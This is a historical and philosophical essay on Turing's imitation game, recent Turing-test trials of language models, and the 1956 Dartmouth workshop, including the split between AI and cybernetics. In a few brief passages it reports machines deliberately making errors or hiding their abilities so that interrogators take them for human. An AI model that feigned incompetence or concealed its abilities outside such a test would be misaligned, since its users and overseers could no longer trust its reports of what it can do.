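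The typed messages separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so that a machine is not marked down for lacking skin, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. C may still ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate in fifteen seconds, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would deliberately introduce mistakes into its arithmetic.

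Turing admits that the odds may be too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is quite unlike what people do. Turing calls this objection very strong, but replies that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. On his account, then, a machine that fails the game may still think, so the game can only count in a machine's favour.

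The paper leaves open whether the machine must pose as a woman or simply as a human being. In the opening section the machine replaces the man, which suggests that it too must pose as a woman. A few pages later the other witness is a man, and the machine apparently has to pass for a human being. Nearly all later experimenters have used the second version.

### From all machines to one computer

Turing wants to admit machines of every kind to the imitation game, including ones whose builders cannot explain how they work, while excluding people born in the usual way. These wishes conflict, since biologists might one day grow a whole person from a single skin cell. He therefore admits only digital computers, and argues that this restriction makes almost no difference.

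Turing's argument concerns discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees every second unless a lever stops it, and lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A short table describes the wheel completely, so a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate it, as the universal machine of 1936 imitates other machines. Every other discrete-state machine also has a table, so if any of them could do well in the game, one digital computer with the right programme could too.

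This does not show that any discrete-state machine can do well. It would come close to showing it if the brain were such a machine, but Turing says the nervous system certainly is not, because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He replies that the interrogator cannot exploit the difference. A differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, might give the value of π as slightly more or less than 3.14. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and nobody could then tell the two apart. The argument is convincing for π, but its extension to an hour's conversation was a conjecture. The language models in recent trials do work this way, drawing each next piece of text from probabilities they have calculated.

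### The forecast

Turing expected that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. That was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester, which held about 165,000 digits. He was less worried about building this storage than about writing enough programme to fill it. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, so at his rate sixty people would need the whole fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion), even if they discarded nothing.

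Many writers have since treated the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, points out that the figure is part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion. A machine could fulfil the prediction by fooling the interrogator in three games out of ten and still do much worse than a man who fools the interrogator in half of them.

Turing made a second forecast in the same paragraph. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he believed that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He presented these views as beliefs, admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them, and said that conjectures do no harm as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts.

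### Four objections

Most of the paper answers nine objections. Turing replies briefly to the views that only immortal souls think and that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He takes telepathy surprisingly seriously, calling the statistical evidence for it overwhelming and suggesting that the competitors be put in a "telepathy-proof room". Four of the other objections have remained influential for much longer.

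Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replies that if feeling is the only proof of thinking, then nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. He says people avoid this conclusion by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagines an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. Asked whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call a machine that gave such answers an easy contrivance.

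People can reject the test without doubting other people's minds, because other people resemble them in body and brain as well as in behavior. A machine that passes the game resembles them only in behavior. Jefferson also wanted the sonnet to come from a feeling, which a transcript cannot show. Turing grants that there is a mystery about consciousness but thinks that nobody needs to solve it before answering his question. That is fair if a thing can think without being conscious, which he assumes.

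The objection from Gödel's theorem relies on proofs like Turing's own from 1936, which shows that any machine meant to predict what other machines will do must fail for some machine. Similarly, for every digital computer that answers yes or no, there is some question that it must get wrong or never answer. According to the objection, a person can see this failure from outside, so people are not subject to the limits of machines.

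Turing replies that nobody has proved that people escape such limits. A person asked "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" cannot correctly answer either "yes" or "no". People often make mistakes on easier questions, and someone who defeats one machine has not defeated every machine. Turing's reply has held up well. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas revived the argument in 1961, claiming that a human mathematician can see the truth of the statement that defeats any given machine. But to know that the statement is true, the mathematician must know that the machine's reasoning is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that if the machine is supposed to be a model of the mathematician's own mind.

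Turing's reply to Lady Lovelace is less secure. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing answers that machines constantly surprise him. He attributes the view that they cannot to the false assumption that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He expects critics to credit the surprise to the person who is surprised, and says that this leads back to the argument from consciousness. But surprise is a weak test of originality, because dice surprise people, and a chess programme that does exactly what its author ordered can beat its author. Turing gives a better answer later in the paper, where he discusses machines that learn.

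According to the objection from informality, people are not machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. A driver knows what to do at a red light and at a green light, but not when both come on together. Turing replies that this conclusion does not follow from the premises that people would be machines if they followed complete rules and that no complete rules exist. He distinguishes rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". There may be complete laws even if there are no complete rules, and failing to find such laws is little evidence that none exist. He had put a small programme on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers from its earlier replies. Turing is right about the logical mistake, but a practical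 objection remains, because if nobody can write down the rules, a programmer cannot either.

### The child machine

Turing proposed writing a programme for a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would try one child programme, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it.

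By 1950 Turing had lost some of his confidence in pleasure and pain as a way to teach machines. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example is the poem "Casabianca". Its first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters, and a pupil who had to find each one through yes-or-no questions, halving the alphabet every time, would need up to 135 answers. If each "no" were a blow, the lesson would be painful. So the machine also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders and state facts.

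Turing also suggested building a complete system of logic into the child machine, so that it could conclude from "teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "everything that teacher says is true" that it should start its homework. McCarthy took up a similar idea at the end of the decade. Turing left open whether a simple child machine or one with built-in logic would be better.

Turing also wanted a random element in the learning, since random search needs no record of what it has already tried. His example, finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, is a poor one. The only such number is 81, so counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, whereas guessing at random takes 149 tries on average. But his point was about problems with many solutions, and he thought teaching was one of them.

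The remark in Turing's paper that has aged best is that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. This answers Lovelace's objection better than Turing's appeal to surprise does, because such a teacher cannot have ordered the machine's behaviour step by step. Present-day language models fit the description fairly closely. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes them as systems that learn to produce language from statistical patterns in text and from rewards. The text serves as Turing's unemotional channel and carries nearly all the information. The comparison fails on quantity, because Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, and no child reads more than a tiny fraction of what these models train on.

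### Definition, evidence or response

Turing's readers have understood him in three main ways on what success in the game would prove. Many take the game as a definition, on which thinking is the ability to pass. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), a study that put people and language models together in anonymous group chats, summarises the test as counting a machine intelligent if the human cannot reliably tell it from a person. Turing did call the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", but he allowed that something could think and still fail, which a definition would rule out. In a 1952 BBC discussion he also said that he did not want to give a definition of thinking.

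The American philosopher James Moor proposed in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976) that the game is a source of evidence. A machine's success would justify concluding that it thinks, just as people's conversation justifies concluding that they do. Like any inference from evidence, this one could be overturned, for instance by what an investigator found inside the machine. Moor's reading fits Turing's admission that failing the game does not prove a machine cannot think, and it does not require identifying thinking with behaviour.

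Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, starts from Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an emotional concept. On her reading, Turing held that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, much as some philosophers say that to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. The interrogator's response is then part of what makes the machine intelligent, and the game specifies the normal conditions. This explains why Turing cared so much about having an average interrogator, which is odd on Moor's reading because an investigator looking for evidence would want an expert.

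If Proudfoot is right, however, discovering how a machine works could never show that it was not intelligent, as long as it kept impressing average interrogators under the right conditions. Turing said in 1948 that a person who has found out a machine's rules stops seeing it as intelligent, but he did not say whether that person has corrected an error or lost a way of seeing the machine.

### A machine that only looks things up

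In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. He first improved the definition he meant to refute. Because judges can be gullible, he dropped them and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block then imagined a machine that meets the definition. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The number of these is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in that time. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. It can continue for the full hour without saying anything foolish. Block concluded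 that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers, and that whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends on the process that produces it.

A common reply is that nobody could build such a machine, and a rough calculation supports this. In one of Jones and Bergen's trials, a fifteen-minute conversation typically ran to 22 messages, about eleven of them from the interrogator. If the interrogator had only 100 sensible things to type at each turn, the machine would need prepared replies for 100¹¹ = 10²² different interrogations. One of the models in that trial, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at the usual precision. Even at one bit per interrogation, the machine would need more than a billion times that much storage.

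Block's machine refutes the definitional reading even if nobody could build it, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. His objection is much weaker against Moor, because evidence only has to be reliable in the actual world, where a machine that converses well for a quarter of an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Proudfoot can give a similar answer, since Turing's claims were about computers that people could really make. But Block's objection still matters for both, because anyone who infers thinking from a good performance is assuming something about the process behind it, and may have to defend that assumption. John Searle made a related point in 1980 with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates symbols without understanding them.

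### The game in practice

For decades machines did badly at the test. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Loebner Prize, held yearly from 1991 to 2019, never awarded the silver or gold medals it offered for passing versions of the test. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that "Eugene Goostman", a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after fooling a third of the judges. They relied on Turing's forecast that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Judges could also attribute almost any odd answer to the boy's age or to his writing in a foreign language.

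Large language models changed the results of such tests. In the 2023 online game "Human or Not?", over 1.5 million people held two-minute chats with either a person or a model. They correctly guessed which it was 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when it was a model. But players met one partner at a time, so they could compare that partner only with their idea of what people are like, whereas Turing's interrogator can compare the machine with a real person.

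Jones and Bergen restored the third player. They first released their results in March 2025 and published them in full in May 2026. In their main studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online volunteers took turns as interrogator and witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and five minutes to decide which was the person. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators were paying attention, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

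Other researchers have run the game with no time limit, including Temtsin and colleagues in New Zealand. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports games held in Finnish, also with no time limit. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the impostor for the real thing.

| Trial | Impostor | Time limit | Games | Impostor chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
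| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 37 | 3% |
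| | a man posing as a woman | none | 37 | 57% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | none | 36 | 44% (8% undecided) |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times out of four, above the usual 50 per cent standard for passing. Strictly speaking, the two were not indistinguishable, because interrogators detected a real difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

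Temtsin and colleagues object that no earlier trial had followed Turing's instructions, because all of them set a time limit and none measured how well a man does against a woman. When they ran both games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but correctly identified the woman in only 16 of 37 games between a man and a woman. Games with the computer lasted about fourteen minutes on average, and the others about twenty-four.

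Their benchmark is an improvement, but their result does not overturn Jones and Bergen's. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and it was instructed to write in formal language, which was probably a handicap. Jones and Bergen's longer trial shows that models can still pass after fifteen minutes, although GPT-5's lead was small. If the New Zealand men are the standard, an impostor has to win about 57 per cent of its games. GPT-4.5 did better, while GPT-5 and LLaMa almost matched that figure. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different people and the 57 per cent comes from 37 games.

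The Finnish trial addresses two of the remaining worries. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and ChatGPT wrote its own persona, so its skill could not have come from the experimenters' instructions. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted in a preregistered plan that the judges would identify the machine, because models learn from relatively little Finnish and the spoken language differs a lot from the written one. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 could not decide. With so few games, the judges might still have been somewhat better than chance, but they did far worse than the New Zealand interrogators. Judges took slang as a sign of a human writer in 23 exchanges and were right in only two of them.

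The 70 per cent mark in Turing's forecast was much easier than it sounded. Online volunteers took ELIZA, a programme from the 1960s, for the human in 27 per cent of their five-minute games. They were therefore right about 73 per cent of the time, within three points of what Turing had predicted for the year 2000. Many of those who chose ELIZA did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI.

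### What the interrogators were judging

Turing expected his interrogators to ask about sonnets, sums and chess. In Jones and Bergen's main studies, only 12 per cent of interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning. Most made small talk, and half asked about feelings, opinions or experiences. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. This complicates all the readings of the test, because a machine now does better by seeming to know less. Moor infers intelligence from good performance, but GPT-4.5 performed well partly by hiding what it could do. Proudfoot's account requires people to respond to the machine as intelligent, but these interrogators were judging who seemed human.

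Jones and Bergen accept that the test has become a measure of humanlikeness. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that "the real issue isn't raw brainpower". Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and the result can differ between communities. They describe an earlier trial among rock climbers in which a model used the slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear.

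The test also depends on who is judging. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. People found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's. But a simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, still separated GPT-5's answers from the human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-5 itself was much better than people at telling them apart. The study used single answers rather than conversations, but it shows that people can miss differences that the classifier detects. A machine that passes with one audience might therefore fail with a better-informed one.

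### After the pass

The philosophers' argument continued in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the title question of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist, not the Bergen who ran the trials. The comment opens with the imitation game and the models' success at it, and bases its case on what the systems can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their verdict that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

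In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus disputes the inference from performance to intelligence. Benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, and success on them does not mean that the ability is general. This objection applies more to Chen and colleagues' overall case than to the imitation game, where the interrogator may ask about anything at any time.

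Another critic objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. The critic argues that the idea of intelligence comes from human beings, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. But knowing that a machine learned by predicting text means knowing how it was taught, and Turing had already warned that the teacher may know little of what goes on inside. Similarly, knowing that natural selection shaped the brain does not explain how the brain does arithmetic. Still, if researchers can examine a machine's internal workings, they have no reason to study only its conversation, and the black-box comparison then ignores evidence.

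Moor's reading therefore holds up best. A pass in the imitation game is evidence of thinking, but it must now be weighed with other evidence about how the machine produces its answers. It doesn't help answer Jefferson's question about feeling. Turing's forecast about the interrogators came true roughly a quarter of a century late. His other forecast, that people would by now speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, has not come true yet.

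## The Dartmouth proposal and the break with cybernetics

Turing expected programmers to need about fifty years to build a machine that could play his game well. Five years after he published that forecast, four Americans offered to make a "significant advance" on parts of the problem in one summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work for two months in 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. McCarthy taught mathematics there, and Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. The other two were Nathaniel Rochester, a designer of IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, whose measure of information Wiener had credited alongside his own.

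### The conjecture

The four based their proposal on the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They offered no evidence for this conjecture, which combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true.

The Dartmouth proposal presupposes that intelligence has separate features that people can describe one by one. It names several, such as using language, forming abstractions and solving problems, but gives no reason to think they can be separated. Understanding "the soup was too hot, so she left it" requires grammar, knowledge of soup and a guess about the woman's wishes, all at once.

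The conjecture also assumes that a description is enough to build a simulation. The Dartmouth proposal supports this by stating that a computer can be programmed to simulate any machine that does a job, which is an informal version of Turing's universal machine. But this applies only once there is a machine to simulate, and the conjecture starts from a description. Turing's 1936 paper shows that a description does not guarantee a machine, because he specified exactly what his machine D should decide and then proved that D cannot exist. The description must therefore give a procedure, not just the desired result. If "precisely" means "as a step-by-step procedure", a description is enough almost by definition, but it remains open whether such a procedure exists for every feature of intelligence.

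The proposal never defends its third claim, that simulation is what matters. For some abilities the claim needs no defence, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them. But the dispute over Jefferson's example, a sonnet written from feeling, is entirely about the difference between simulating and doing. After the workshop, McCarthy circulated a list of interested people in which he defined the problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them, a behavioural criterion close to Turing's. Many later writers quote this definition as part of the 1955 proposal. Grace Solomonoff does so in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, but adds that the copy belonging to her husband Ray, one of the participants, lacks it.

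To meet a definition by behaviour, a machine only has to produce the right results, whereas simulating every aspect of learning sounds like copying how a mind works. Rochester described both routes in his part of the proposal. A researcher could find out how the brain produces original ideas and copy the process, or pick problems that need originality and write a program to solve them. He thought either would probably succeed in the end, though he could not tell "how many years or generations" it would take.

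Language models have since made the conjecture harder to judge. Nobody has written a precise account of how people use language, yet these models use it fluently. Their builders precisely described a learning procedure, and the models learned the rest from text. A trained model's billions of numbers could be considered a precise description of the ability, which would support the conjecture. But the conjecture had little to do with this success as a research plan, in which people first describe an ability and then program it.

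### Seven topics

The proposal lists seven "aspects" of the problem.

| Topic | What the authors thought |
|---|---|
| Automatic computers | The main obstacle is writing good programs, and lack of machine capacity matters less |
| Using a language | Much human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture |
| Neuron nets | Researchers should find out how a set of idealised nerve cells could form concepts |
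| Size of a calculation | A theory of efficiency is needed, because trying every answer in turn takes too long |
| Self-improvement | A truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself |
| Abstractions | Researchers should classify kinds of abstraction and find ways for machines to form them from sensory data |
| Randomness and creativity | Creative thinking may be competent thinking with some controlled randomness added |

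The Dartmouth proposal's section on language sketches a theory of thought in which generalising means admitting a new word, together with rules that connect sentences containing it to other sentences. A child who learns "mammal" might acquire the rules that every dog is a mammal and every mammal has a heart, and could then conclude that a dog has a heart. The proposal acknowledges that nobody had made this idea precise or worked out examples.

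A combination lock illustrates the Dartmouth proposal's concern about the size of a calculation. Checking one combination is quick, but a lock with ten dials of ten digits has 10¹⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a thousand a second could need about 116 days to open it. With two more dials, it could need about 32 years. Questions of this kind later grew into computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science.

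The judgement about machine capacity has held up less well. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the imitation game, needs roughly 40 million times the storage of the Manchester computer that Turing used in 1950. No machine of the 1950s could have run a program of that kind.

The Dartmouth proposal lists neuron nets and self-improvement among its topics and names McCulloch and Pitts. It omits feedback control, and neither Wiener's name nor the word "cybernetics" appears in it.

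Feedback does appear in the individual research plans attached to the proposal. Shannon wanted to extend information theory to networks in which information flows "in many closed loops", where he expected delay to become very important. Minsky described a machine that could learn "goal-seeking" behaviour by trial and error, given a signal of success or failure. He thought its behaviour would stay at a low level unless it built an internal model of its surroundings and tried out actions in the model first. McCarthy was more sceptical. He thought that applying trial and error directly to the link between the senses and the muscles would never produce very complicated behaviour. He thought it had to be applied at a higher level, to conjectures expressed in a language, and he proposed to design an artificial language for the purpose.

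### The summer of 1956

The Dartmouth proposal requested $13,500, although the items in its budget add up to $13,000. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble". He wrote that "mathematical models for thought" were challenging in the long run but still hard to grasp clearly.

Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the workshop from notes that Ray Solomonoff and another participant, Trenchard More, took at the time. It ran for about eight weeks, from around June 18 to August 17. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and between three and eight people attended on most days. Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty names, including three leading cyberneticians: McCulloch, Ashby, and Wiener's co-author Bigelow.

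Minsky had predicted that the group would reach "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters", but they spent part of one afternoon looking up "heuristic" in a dictionary. On August 7 McCarthy asked his colleagues about working together on chess. Bigelow was "tolerant of chess", Rochester would go along if there was nothing better, and Minsky was very much against it. The group never found a common project.

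Newell and Simon came for only a few days, but McCarthy remembered them as "the stars of the show". They brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM reported on a program that learned to play draughts. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that he suggested a shortcut to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program. If move A guarantees a draw, and one reply to move B would lose the game, the program can drop B without examining any other replies. Bernstein was unconvinced, but the shortcut became a standard technique called alpha-beta pruning. Minsky proposed a geometry program that would draw a figure and try to prove only statements that were true in the drawing. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working version by 1959.

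Ray Solomonoff said the summer had given him an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is". In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy, the organiser, agreed that there had been no real joint work but thought the workshop had mattered because it gave the subject a name.

### Why McCarthy chose the name

"Cybernetics" was the obvious name at the time. In 1950 Ray Solomonoff told a girlfriend that cybernetics, by which he meant thinking machines, had been his chief interest for four or five years. McCarthy gave the best-known explanation for choosing "artificial intelligence" instead in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He wrote that one reason for inventing the term was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to accept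 Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him.

The review mentions a 1987 conference, so McCarthy wrote it more than thirty years after the event. His recollections of 1987 and 2006 give a different reason. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, a modest title that Shannon preferred, and many of the papers disappointed McCarthy because they had little to do with intelligence. This time he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Neither recollection mentions Wiener. The two reasons are compatible, but McCarthy misremembered some details. In 1987, for example, he recalled asking the foundation for $15,000.

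Papers from the time support part of the story. McCarthy's 1955 doubts about trial and error apply directly to Ashby's Homeostat, so he did disagree intellectually with some cybernetic work. Wiener is also missing from Ray Solomonoff's attendance list and from the list McCarthy circulated afterwards. More's longer list includes him near the bottom, but it mixes people who came with people someone had suggested.

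The same papers count against a break with cybernetics as a whole. In June 1955 McCarthy and Shannon suggested Ashby as a participant, and they considered the British information theorist Donald MacKay. A month before the workshop opened, McCarthy expected Bigelow and MacKay to stay all summer. Ashby spoke on July 23, and those present noted two faults in his Homeostat. It had no memory, so after learning A and then B, it took as long to relearn A as it had to learn it the first time. Its search time also grew exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy said that the only real problem was how to speed up search, and Ray Solomonoff wrote that Ashby "feels the same but has fewer ideas".

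McCarthy also recalled in the review that he, Minsky, Newell and Simon had approached intelligence differently from Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch. That was true of Minsky later, but in 1955 he was still working on learning in nerve nets and counted McCulloch among his influences. He later said that Ray Solomonoff's ideas about symbols had replaced his older approach. McCarthy also wrote that the cyberneticians built special machines, while the Dartmouth group came to think that the way forward was to program general-purpose computers. This claim is more persuasive, and the proposal confirms it.

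Historians tend to date the separation later. *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as beginning as a brand that took in several existing lines of research, including neural networks from cybernetics. AI's leaders drew firm boundaries against those older fields during the 1960s, as AI settled into computer science departments. The evidence from 1956 fits this account better than it fits McCarthy's memory. In 1955 McCarthy seems to have avoided only the word "cybernetics" and Norbert Wiener himself.

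### Did AI take the money?

The neuroscientist Peter Cariani argued in 2010 that advocates of symbolic AI gained control of national research funding by the mid-1960s and cut off funding for cybernetics, including work on neural networks. Cyberneticians tell a similar story. In his 2021 talk *Cybernetics and the AI Crisis*, Pangaro, then president of the American Society for Cybernetics, describes the rise of symbolic AI after 1956 alongside the long decline of his own field.

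The timing fits. *Conjoined Twins* reports citation counts in which work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work until the early 1960s and much less cited in the 1970s and 1980s. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) also helped to discredit simple networks. But the change in citations is not evidence of who redirected the funding.

According to McCarthy, AI was funded with new money. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider complained that the American military was building large command systems without paying for the science behind them. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave him an office and a budget to fix this, and he and his successors considered AI relevant. McCarthy had a stake in the matter, and a field can suffer when new money goes elsewhere, but by his account AI did not take over existing grants. At least one sponsor, the Rockefeller Foundation,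 supported both fields, paying for Wiener's work with Rosenblueth in the 1940s and for Dartmouth a decade later.

AI's leaders did not control the funding for long, either. In 1969 Congress required ARPA's basic research to have a direct military purpose, which Grace Solomonoff says cut off civilian work. Critical government reports led to cuts in AI funding in the United States after 1966 and in Britain after 1973.

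Cybernetics may also have declined because of internal problems. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, notes that writers usually blame its collapse on outside causes such as lack of funds, and looks instead for a philosophical cause in the cybernetic idea of a machine. According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Ronald Kline argues in his 2015 book that cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a field of study, a worldview and a fad. Cariani is probably right that symbolic AI won the large new grants, but the claim that its advocates deliberately destroyed cybernetics needs evidence from the funding agencies' files.

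### Wiener's agenda under McCarthy's name

In 2018 the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan argued that Wiener's agenda had since displaced McCarthy's as the dominant one, "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". Jordan wrote that McCarthy had tied AI to logic, while Wiener had tied cybernetics to statistics, pattern recognition and control. A similar remark had appeared in a 2016 review of Kline's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine.

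Wiener's predictor estimated the next point of a curve from the statistics of its past, and language models similarly learn by predicting the next piece of text from what came before. Training a neural network also resembles negative feedback, because the procedure measures the gap between the output and the target and adjusts the connections to reduce it.

*Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) describes a revival of Wiener's ideas about stability and feedback. It studies programs that choose their own training data. In self-training, a program learns from labelled examples, labels new ones, adds those with the highest confidence and learns again, so a wrong label can lead the next version to repeat the mistake. Rodemann and Bailie prove that the final data can be no further from the real population than the first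 sample was, plus the distance the program has since moved it. If those distances are 0.1 and 0.3, the total is at most 0.4, and a user can stop the program before the sum grows too large. Wiener and Bigelow had a similar worry about predictors that began to oscillate.

Jordan's division between the two men doesn't quite fit Dartmouth, though. Neuron nets were on the agenda there, and Ray Solomonoff, the participant who thought hardest about prediction, asked McCarthy how to continue a long sequence of symbols that described real events. The next day, McCarthy asked him to imagine that they found a computer in an old house that had printed the whole sequence so far. He suggested that they would bet on the next symbol it printed. Solomonoff later built a theory on this idea, in which every program that reproduces the sequence contributes to the prediction and shorter programs count for more.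 After 01010101, the program "repeat 01" predicts 0. The program "print 01010101, then only 1s" predicts 1, but it is longer, so 0 is more likely.

McCarthy distrusted probabilities because he thought the search would become too large. He was wrong, but neural networks today run as programs on digital computers, as he had wanted. Their statistics came largely from Wiener's side, and the way of building machines from Turing's and McCarthy's. Jordan expected the trend to reverse, but so far it has not.

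### One name for many things

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or translate are separate systems, and giving them one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. She also objects that calling the proposal's central claim a conjecture let McCarthy and his colleagues build on it without supporting it or defining their terms.

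One reply, found in McCarthy's 1987 recollection, is that the name expresses a long-term goal. *Conjoined Twins* likewise describes AI as a general goal that left room for many approaches. A field can have one aim and many tools, as medicine does, and Bender accepts that the phrase names a research field. She would answer that the goal is no clearer than the word "intelligence". That is a fair criticism of the definition, but the goals listed in 1955, such as using language and solving problems, are clear enough to work on. The point about separate systems has also weakened, because a single large language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems, though predicting protein shapes is still mostly done by specialised systems.

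McCarthy said in 2006 that he wanted the name "artificial intelligence" to focus the participants' attention. If it was also meant as marketing, it did not seem to impress Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had been asked to fund the workshop. Newell and Simon kept calling their work "complex information processing" for years.

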